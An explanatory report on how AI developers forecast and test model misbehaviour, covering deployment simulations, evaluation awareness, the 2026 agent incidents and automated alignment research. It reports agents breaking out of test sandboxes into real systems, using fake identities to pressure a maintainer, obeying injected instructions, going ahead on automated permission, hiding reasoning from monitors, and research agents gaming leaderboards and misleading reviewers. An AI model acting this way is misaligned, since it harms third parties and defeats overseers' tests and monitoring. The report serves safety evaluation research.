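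Outsiders also lack the private reasoning that OpenAI's graders read. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The error grew more for some failures than for others. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This is expected, because a grader that sees only a confident answer can hardly tell that the model is hiding doubts.

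Public prompts let researchers compare models from different companies, even though the companies do not share their users' conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four laboratories and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

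This agreement is not evidence about real failure rates, because the researchers had no production data from the other laboratories. Both methods may simply rank generally better models higher, and Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary faults such as hallucination may drive both rankings. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, but a judge from another company would have been a better check.

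### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI still publishes forecasts in its system cards, but it has not yet shown that they were accurate. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, gave estimates based on GPT-5.4 conversations and called the method "still experimental". By the GPT-5.6 card in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 estimates with what happened after release. It promised to prioritize such checks in future cards.

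In April, OpenAI estimated that about 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies might break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Most of this drop must come from changes in the measurement, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the July method.

The July forecasts for Sol included that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, poor mental-health replies would fall by a similar amount, and misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, without correcting for testing many categories. In 20 such tests, about two would look significant by chance even if the models were identical, so some of these changes may not be real.

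OpenAI also found no calculator hacking in the simulated replies. After the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result alone would not be very reassuring, but the simulation has improved since then. When OpenAI used it to imitate GPT-5.5, a model already in use, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, simulating a known model on its own conversations is easier than forecasting a new one, and a median gives little information about the worst category. OpenAI could show whether the simulation was right by publishing Sol's real rate of calculator hacking.

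OpenAI's forecasts for its own staff's use of coding agents have been partly checked once. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks and forecast more severity 3 behaviour than with GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When staff began to use the model, monitoring showed increases "of similar magnitude". This is a useful success in predicting a serious type of failure, but the card's discussion gives no figures for the comparison, and some of the test conversations came from an early version of Sol itself.

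OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks and forecast that GPT-6 Astra would produce about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than Sol, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from what customers do, so this is not a direct forecast for the public.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *GPT-5.6*) approves of the shift from hard prompts towards real traffic, because he cares more about how often a model produces hateful text in practice than about whether someone can provoke it. But he complains that many of the scores can't be compared with those in earlier cards because the methods changed.

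Other laboratories have so far studied different questions. Anthropic checked Bloom on models with deliberately planted faults, which showed that the tool can detect a fault but didn't measure how often users will encounter it. Williams and colleagues have asked other developers to test how well public conversations predict their own models' failure rates. Each developer could do this without releasing private conversations, by running its current model on the public WildChat conversations and publishing the failure rates beside those from its own traffic.

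## Why do rebuilt tests differ from real use?

A rebuilt test can differ from real use in four ways. Its prompts may be unusual because someone chose them for their difficulty. Users may ask the new model different questions than they asked the old one. The test may lack part of the live product, such as a working search tool. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

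A developer can avoid unusual prompts by sampling conversations at random, and can limit the effect of changing users by sampling recent ones. Fixing a poor copy of the product takes engineering work. Confirming that a model can no longer distinguish the test from real use is harder, because the model may detect a clue that the developer overlooked.

### What caused the errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts?

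Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the environment from the effect of changed conversations by simulating GPT-5.4 twice. The first simulation, the forecast, used prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. After the release, they repeated the simulation with prefixes from GPT-5.4's own conversations. This gave them three rates for each kind of failure: the forecast rate F, the rate S in the second simulation, and the real rate R in ChatGPT.

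F and S come from the same model in the same environment, so a gap between them comes from the conversations. S and R come from the same model in conversations from the same period, so a gap between them comes from the environment. The forecast's total error is the product of the two gaps:

F/R = (F/S) × (S/R)

Suppose F is 10 per 100,000 replies, S is 20 and R is 60. Using the old conversations halves the forecast and the environment cuts it to a third, so together they make it too low by a factor of 6. But the two errors can also partly cancel, which can make the forecast fairly accurate even when each error is large. If F were 40, the old conversations would double the forecast while the environment still cut it to a third, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of only 1.5.

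In the GPT-5.4 study, the environment caused most of the largest errors. The changed conversations altered the simulated rates by at most a factor of about 2.5, so with a perfect environment no error would have been larger than that. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

This failure involves a browser tool, so it makes sense that it was sensitive to the environment. But the researchers suspect that most of the environment error arose because their simulation generated replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but they don't say which difference between the pipelines mattered. OpenAI calls the finding good news because it expects improving a simulation to be easier than predicting how users will change.

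The limit of 2.5 is less certain than it looks, because the researchers measured the effect of the conversations inside the faulty environment. If the model could rarely use the simulated browser as a calculator, calculator hacking would be rare on both sets of prefixes. The two sets would then look alike even if GPT-5.4's real users gave it far more sums to do. Repeating the comparison with the repaired pipeline would show whether the limit holds.

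The limit also applies only to one fairly small change of model. Williams and colleagues warn that a new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for, in ways that old conversations can't show. Traffic also varies without such a change. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study date from 11 December to 31 January, which includes the winter holidays, while the GPT-5.4 conversations date from 12 to 26 March. The median variation in weekly failure rates while one model was in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's adjustments to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers now think that prefixes from the most recent weeks would probably have given better forecasts than prefixes from the whole period.

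The comparison can't detect errors that come from leaving the same conversations out of both the forecasts and the real rates. For example, the study excluded conversations with attached files, so if GPT-5.4 misbehaved more often in them, neither would show it.

### Why do hard prompts predict poorly?

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so artificial wording can't explain why they predicted changes less well than the simulation did. Models recognizing that they were being tested is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI says its tests drawn from production traffic don't have that problem, although Williams and colleagues did not include Challenging Prompts when they measured recognition.

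Selection is the more likely explanation. The prompts come from situations where earlier models failed, so they test whether a new model still fails there, but its failure rate in real use also depends on situations where no earlier model failed.

For example, in the category OpenAI calls non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with illegal acts that involve no physical violence, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the hard prompts and GPT-5.4 failed none. In ChatGPT, the failure rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, or about 14%. The remaining failures were presumably in conversations unlike the hard prompts OpenAI had collected. The simulation, which used ordinary conversations, forecast a rate of 12.0. Unsafe advice about self-harm also fell by nearly three quarters on the hard prompts but by only about a quarter in real use.

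OpenAI could partly correct for selection if it knew how likely each conversation was to enter the set. It could then give more weight to the kinds it had undersampled, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey. But those probabilities aren't known for a collection of past failures. The collection also excludes every conversation in which all earlier models behaved well, and weighting can't make up for cases that are completely absent.

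OpenAI has not shown that selecting hard prompts is what makes the tests differ from real use. It runs those prompts without the product's other safeguards, so the environment may also contribute. A direct test would run the hard prompts and a random sample of prefixes through the same environment with the same grader. If the random sample still predicted real changes better, selection would be the reason.

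### How can a test include tools?

A chatbot's reply may depend only on the text of the conversation, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the results of its tool calls. A coding agent may make hundreds of these calls in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and services that often change. Suppose an agent deleted a colleague's folder in March after a backup service failed. By June the folder is gone and the service works again, so a new model given the same instructions would not face the same choice.

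The developer could restore the folder, but often can't restore every outside service as it was. Connecting the unreleased model to live systems instead would be dangerous, because it might delete real files or leak private information.

OpenAI's answer is to have a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes the result that the tool would have returned. Nothing happens outside the test. Williams and colleagues gave this tool simulator four aids:

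1. *The original run.* If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, and for a similar call it can adapt the old result. It can also repeat temporary faults, such as a service being down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
2. *The code as it was.* The simulator has a copy of the codebase from the time of the conversation, inside an isolated container. It can run many commands there and return the actual output.
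3. *Past tool calls.* A database of calls and responses from other conversations shows the simulator what a typical response looks like.
4. *Read-only access to network services.* The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

The researchers tested this design on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each session while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, received the shared history followed by the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid that the researchers tested seemed to help by itself, and the benefits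 seemed to add up.

A result near 50% could also mean the discriminator was poor. The researchers reduced this risk by having AI agents alternately improve the simulator's and discriminator's instructions over eight rounds. Still, the same model wrote the tool results and judged them, so it may have missed patterns typical of its own output. A comparison of behaviour is stronger evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI says they were "just about" within the error bars.

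The simulator is probably least realistic when the new agent does something the old one never did, which is when a safety test most needs realism. As long as the new agent follows the old one's path, the simulator can copy recorded results. If the agent instead opens a service unrelated to its task, for example, the simulator has less to copy and may have to invent a response. An implausible response could make the agent stop or reveal that the service is fake. Such sessions are rare, so simulating them poorly would hardly affect the average score. The sample also contained only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, and these may be easier to reconstruct than others.

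OpenAI used a similar simulator in September 2026 to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. According to OpenAI, the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. That is lower than the earlier 49.5%, but the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation may have become less convincing or the new judge may have been better at telling the two apart.

### Do models recognise the tests?

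A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks no one can be hurt. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each came from real use or an evaluation. A monitor searched the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would misbehave. Another monitor searched for any reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

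| Source of the transcripts | Classified as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (covert pursuit of other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
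| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The study also included two of OpenAI's private tests. Across all the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts as evaluations, relying mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for evaluations often came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

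GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME problem as a test when asked, but it reasoned about grading in only 1.5% of them. Recognizing a test matters for safety testing only if it changes what the model does. The monitors judged that metagaming influenced the model's decisions much more in the scheming and reward-hacking tests than in ordinary use. They based that judgement on the model's written reasoning, which may not fully explain why it acted.

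The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of 15 datasets, which tests whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. This dataset contains about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts, and GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 43.7% of those 6,000, perhaps partly because the task is about evaluation. Across the other 14 datasets the rate was about 1.8%, and in eight of them it was zero. Even 1.8% is about 100 times the rate in real traffic, but developers can't assume that every artificial test prompts such mentions equally often.

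The simulation did well on all three measures, but a test may still be inaccurate even if the model can't recognise it as a test. GPT-5.2 could not tell simulations made with this general method from real use, yet the same general method also produced the calculator-hacking forecast for GPT-5.4. A simulated search tool can work differently from the real one without giving any sign that it is part of a test.

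Agents seem to suspect a test more often in rebuilt tasks than in real use. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra's greater awareness could have explained why it received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol (34 compared with 73, over 54,218 tasks). But when OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Stated awareness therefore probably doesn't account for the improvement, although the numbers of flags are small.

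Removing those tasks doesn't remove cases where the model was aware but didn't say so. This is a real possibility with Astra, because OpenAI also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra before release, found stated awareness in 41.1% of its samples at a very high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. A critical commentary, *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign.

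The computer on which a test runs can also contain clues. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an open-source agent in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and reported in April 2026 that, despite its precautions, the agent had worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and part of the institute's research history. An agent that discovers it is on an evaluator's computer has good reason to suspect a test, even if its task looks realistic.

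### Have the agent incidents of 2026 become tests?

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The agents were taking a test rather than serving users, but they reached real systems. A test that safely recreates such an incident needs imitation targets that the agent could plausibly believe are real.

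OpenAI has turned parts of the Hugging Face incident into tests. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises central to the incident. In each problem, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text from a permitted target. OpenAI hid a second copy of the text on a planted service that the agent had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of its runs, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of them.

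The difference between the models is large, but OpenAI cautions that zero attacks on two planted services is weak evidence about other settings. Both models also reasoned about oversight much more in this test than in simulated coding work. Astra's reasoning was mostly about whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol's also covered how the trap had been built. The planted service belonged to the test's own infrastructure, so the result doesn't show how often either model would attack an outside company.

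Another test covers communication between agents, which OpenAI also observed in the incident. The agent has an ordinary browsing task but can reach a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke the behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't show how often Sol would follow such instructions in real use. The company also says that none of its measurements covers messages between agents working for the same user, although it has seen such messages in internal testing.

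AISI's *Incident Report* describes its own incident in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, which AISI ran with seven models, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed internet access so the agents could download tools. The instructions said which networks were in scope, but OpenAI notes that they did not explicitly say how the agents could use the internet.

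AISI then built a contained test of similar behaviour and used it on GPT-6 Astra before release. Language models simulate the tools, and nothing the agent does can reach a real network. The agent faces a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, AISI based the test on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. The card doesn't name the cases, but AISI's own incident was very probably one of them. It involved such an attack and closely matches the test, down to the fake identities.

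According to the card, Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked them in only 2 of 500. A developer who cleared up that ambiguity while rebuilding the incident would therefore have seen almost none of these attacks, and might have concluded that the model was safe.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security's account doesn't explain why Astra's rate is more than twice the one in the system card. AISI may have used different scenarios, a different version of Astra or a different definition of success, so we can't assume the two figures measure the same thing.

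It is also hard to check the simulation against the live incident. GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its limits in 1 of its 35 live runs, or about 3%. That result is compatible with any true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, so it is weak evidence for the simulation's 6.3%, and the two figures count different actions under different conditions. Testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in the simulation would be more informative, because it was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and for 9 of the 10 runs in which they occurred. If the simulation is faithful, Mythos 5 should misbehave in it often, but Help Net Security gives results only for OpenAI's models.

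AISI's main reservation is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the targets are fake, the test exaggerates the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits, so an agent that believes nothing is real may be more likely to attack real targets. AISI was running further experiments on this question when the system card came out. It could, for example, correct the mistakes Astra noticed and see whether the rate of attacks falls.

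The simulated supervisor may also have made Astra more likely to go ahead. When Astra tried to ask for permission, as it did in 81% of cases, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, whereas a human supervisor would probably have refused. In 27% of cases, Astra went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising them as automated. But an agent that treats an automated message as permission would also be dangerous in real use, where people often leave agents to work unattended.

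Since its incident, AISI has begun requiring a justification for internet access in each test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. Tighter containment can make a test less like real use, and it doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its newest simulated company network with the internet off. The two models succeeded in all 23 runs that finished, but a setup error had given them more access at the start than AISI intended. The results therefore apply only to an attacker who is already inside the network.

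It is unclear whether tests of this kind stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, which is the same broad fault that tests rebuilt from incidents are meant to detect. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* (Punto Informatico, 2026) links the decision to concern that current safeguards may not be enough for future models, but it gives no source and mentions no specific test.

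## Do the tests let automated researchers find fixes that hold?

After a test shows that a model misbehaves, someone still has to find a change in training that stops the behaviour without harming anything else. That usually takes many attempts, which AI agents can now make themselves. Two projects from Anthropic's fellowship programme show how well this works. A3 starts from a single bad reply, while a larger study from August 2026 starts from established public benchmarks.

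### From one bad reply to a retrained model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an "Automated Alignment Agent" that takes one example of unwanted behaviour and retrains the model to stop it. The agent first has a model explain how the example produced the failure. For the candle shop, the explanation might be that the user announced her commitment before asking for an opinion. This becomes the first hypothesis about what kind of query is likely to cause the failure.

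A3 then forms new hypotheses by changing an existing one in at most two ways, for example by replacing the shop with a novel. For each hypothesis, it uses Bloom to generate 20 harmful queries meant to provoke the failure. It also writes 20 benign counterparts by replacing the problematic part of each query. It measures how often the model fails on the harmful queries and overreacts to the benign ones, and uses both rates to choose the next hypotheses. The experiments ran ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each, so one failure produced roughly 2,000 to 2,400 queries.

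For sycophancy, most of the harmful queries were conversations in which the user wrongly rejects a correct answer, and the model should stand firm. In the benign queries, the user rightly objects to the model's wrong first answer, and the model should change its mind.

A3 uses 70% of the data for training and 20% for validation, both drawn from the same hypotheses. It keeps the remaining 10%, drawn from hypotheses that differ substantially from the training ones, for a final test. A second agent then fine-tunes the model, mixing in ordinary post-training data so that the model keeps its other skills. After each run, the agent adjusts the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of ordinary data and the weight of each hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues gave the agent 30 runs to reach a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on general benchmarks, with as few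 overreactions as possible.

The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. On A3's own final test, the repaired model was sycophantic in 5.3% of the harmful conversations and overreacted in 1.1% of the benign ones. Its sycophancy rate on an outside benchmark fell from 68% to 42%. Its scores on two general benchmarks hardly changed.

The difference between 5.3% and 42% shows how misleading a developer's own test can be. The two tests differ in difficulty and in what they count as sycophancy, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a developer who saw only the 5.3% would have thought the fault was nearly gone. Every query in A3's final test came from the same generator as the training data, and every hypothesis was derived from the same example, so the test resembled the training data even though some hypotheses were held out.

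Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen on a published set of anti-sycophancy examples. The resulting model was more sycophantic on A3's tests and did worse on the outside benchmark. They reused the settings that had suited A3's data, so the published examples might have done better with settings chosen for them.

The repair worked much less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where A3 reduced sycophancy by only a little over 2 percentage points and overreactions by about 6. Llama easily lost other skills during training. When the researchers trained it on a random mix of the data with settings they had tuned by hand for Qwen, its score on a general benchmark fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this by making 85% of the training mix ordinary data, which left only 15% for the repair. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the safety examples to the model's main post-training instead. This may well work better,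 but a developer would have to repeat a much larger training run to find out whether the repair had worked.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents more freedom in the August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, letting them choose the training method as well as the data. The study covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that still had plenty of room to improve.

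Four "librarian" agents first surveyed the research on the failure. Five research agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel. Each of them repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method. Because the paper is fixed before training, the agent can't adjust its reasoning to fit the result.
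3. Monitoring models check the code against the paper. They reject any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the score on a shared leaderboard.

The team stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores levelled off. Over the ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

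Each failure had three to five benchmarks for hill-climbing. On each one, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s is the trained model's score and s₀ is the untrained model's. The final score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 43% but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes none of the gap on the third, the geometric mean is zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

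The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 79% for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model reads) and 67% for jailbreaks. Sycophancy was the hardest to fix, at 26%. That figure is a geometric mean over three benchmarks. The best method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback on users' work and 33% on a test of social sycophancy, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third, which tests whether a user's opinion sways factual answers. The repaired model might have been much franker about the candle shop and still have given in to a user who was wrong about a fact.

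The training method mattered more than the data in the one case that Chen and colleagues examined closely. When the agents could use only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, they closed at most 6% of the sycophancy gap, whatever data they used. The most successful method pushed the model's activations away from sycophancy to create a less sycophantic "teacher", then trained the unmodified model to match the teacher's outputs. The finding may not apply widely, because this comparison used one run per condition on a 2-billion-parameter model, and A3 got a useful improvement from ordinary fine-tuning on a larger model.

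An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost just under $1,000, not counting GPUs.

### Did the agents do better than people?

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, so one idea could cost $1,200, more than the model fees for a team of agents. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

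However, the human researchers never saw a score. They submitted a written plan for other people to implement and had no chance to correct it. The agents had about 150 attempts and could learn from each one, so Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result may reflect the value of rapid feedback more than the quality of the agents' ideas.

Anthropic's summary of the study makes the difference between the agents and the people look larger than it was. It gives the share of the deception gap closed as 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, but the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, each with many attempts, while the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one. That would mean the best human idea closed roughly two thirds of the gap, which is a strong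 result for someone who had never run the experiment.

Human ideas did not help the agents either. In 30 further runs, the researchers told the agents to start from one of the human proposals, and those runs did about as well as 30 runs without a proposal. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave five agents a different human idea each, but within about 20 methods the agents were exploring no more widely than usual.

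Guidance did help in an earlier Anthropic experiment. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Giving each agent a different broad direction made the search faster and the final score higher. A broad direction leaves an agent free to choose its own experiments, which may explain why it helped when a detailed plan didn't.

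### How much of the best score is luck?

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 150 scores lies on average about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method will look about 5 points better than it is, even though nobody has cheated. If the developer measures it again on fresh questions, the advantage will disappear.

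The effect is smaller when the methods really differ. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise is still 2, a high score is mostly earned. The winner's score is then too high by only about 1 point:

2.65 × 2² / √(10² + 2²) ≈ 1.0

The best method closed 82% of the deception gap, which is therefore too much to put down to luck, but a difference of a few points between the leading methods could easily be luck. Luck can also distort comparisons between runs. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's results, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They treat this drop as only suggestive, because repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that.

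After the runs, a monitoring model read every agent's transcript and found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

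The monitor found these cases partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might be harder to catch. Blocking tricks in advance is also difficult. In the earlier experiment, some agents changed their answer to one test question at a time and watched the overall score to work out the correct answer. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks their agents used, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment.

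A developer can limit both luck and cheating by scoring the leading methods again on questions the agents could never query. The retest is quick because it covers perhaps five methods instead of 150.

### Do the fixes work on other tests?

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents, in files they had no permission to read. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had no real effect, that would happen about one time in a thousand.

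Each hidden benchmark had to test the same underlying mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve scores on. For deception, that mechanism was lying under pressure; lying on instruction would need a different test. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection. The results show that the fixes generalise to new examples of the same problem, but they don't show that a fix for one kind of flattery will stop another.

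The researchers then tested the models with Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking misbehaviour. The best methods improved on the untrained models for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns, but the size of the improvement varied widely. The table compares the benchmark results for two failures with Petri's scores in three-turn conversations, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10 (worst).

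| Failure | Gap closed on the benchmarks | Petri score, untrained | Petri score, median method | Petri score, winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 79% | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Deception | 82% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

For prompt injection, the winning method closed about 86% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, but only about 28% for deception, although the benchmark results were nearly the same. Petri is a demanding test because it scores the worst moment in each conversation. Even so, a developer could not have predicted from the benchmarks which fix would hold up better.

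Most of the improvement on Petri also came early. For both failures, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. The agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or small models may be unable to improve much further. Chen and colleagues could not tell which, because they audited only four methods for each failure. If this pattern holds generally, a team would gain more from writing a new test halfway through a search than from continuing to raise scores on the old ones.

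The benchmarks and Petri can rank methods differently. In a separate sycophancy run that allowed only methods a judge considered novel, the best method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% in the ordinary run. On Petri, it did worse than the ordinary method and only slightly better than the untrained model.

#### Climbing a single benchmark

For a developer who has rebuilt one failure, the most important result comes from an experiment in which a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one of the usual benchmarks to optimise against. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. It also closed 69% on the benchmark that the researchers had reserved as the hidden test, so a developer who had only that hidden test would have concluded that the fix generalised.

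Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team trying to raise its score on a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks they had not seen, the winners were on average no better than the untrained model.

A test rebuilt from one complaint is more like these single benchmarks than like the full set. Before letting agents optimize against it, the developer should build several tests of the same failure from different sources, including an outside benchmark, and keep at least two more hidden from the agents.

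#### Larger models

The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained, though the largest of these had only 14 billion parameters. Two further runs used larger models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, and 12 agents per run spent a week trying to fix ten failures at once. The improvements were partial. The average Petri score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger one. Each agent had eight GPUs, so each run had about 16,000 GPU-hours available.

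The test closest to a commercial setting used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, apparently based on the number of examples.

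That comparison gives the automated method an advantage, because Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, and the audit covered only ten failures, whereas Anthropic's own training has to prepare the model for everything its users do. The study also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model normally receives before release. Still, the result is evidence that the approach is not limited to very small models.

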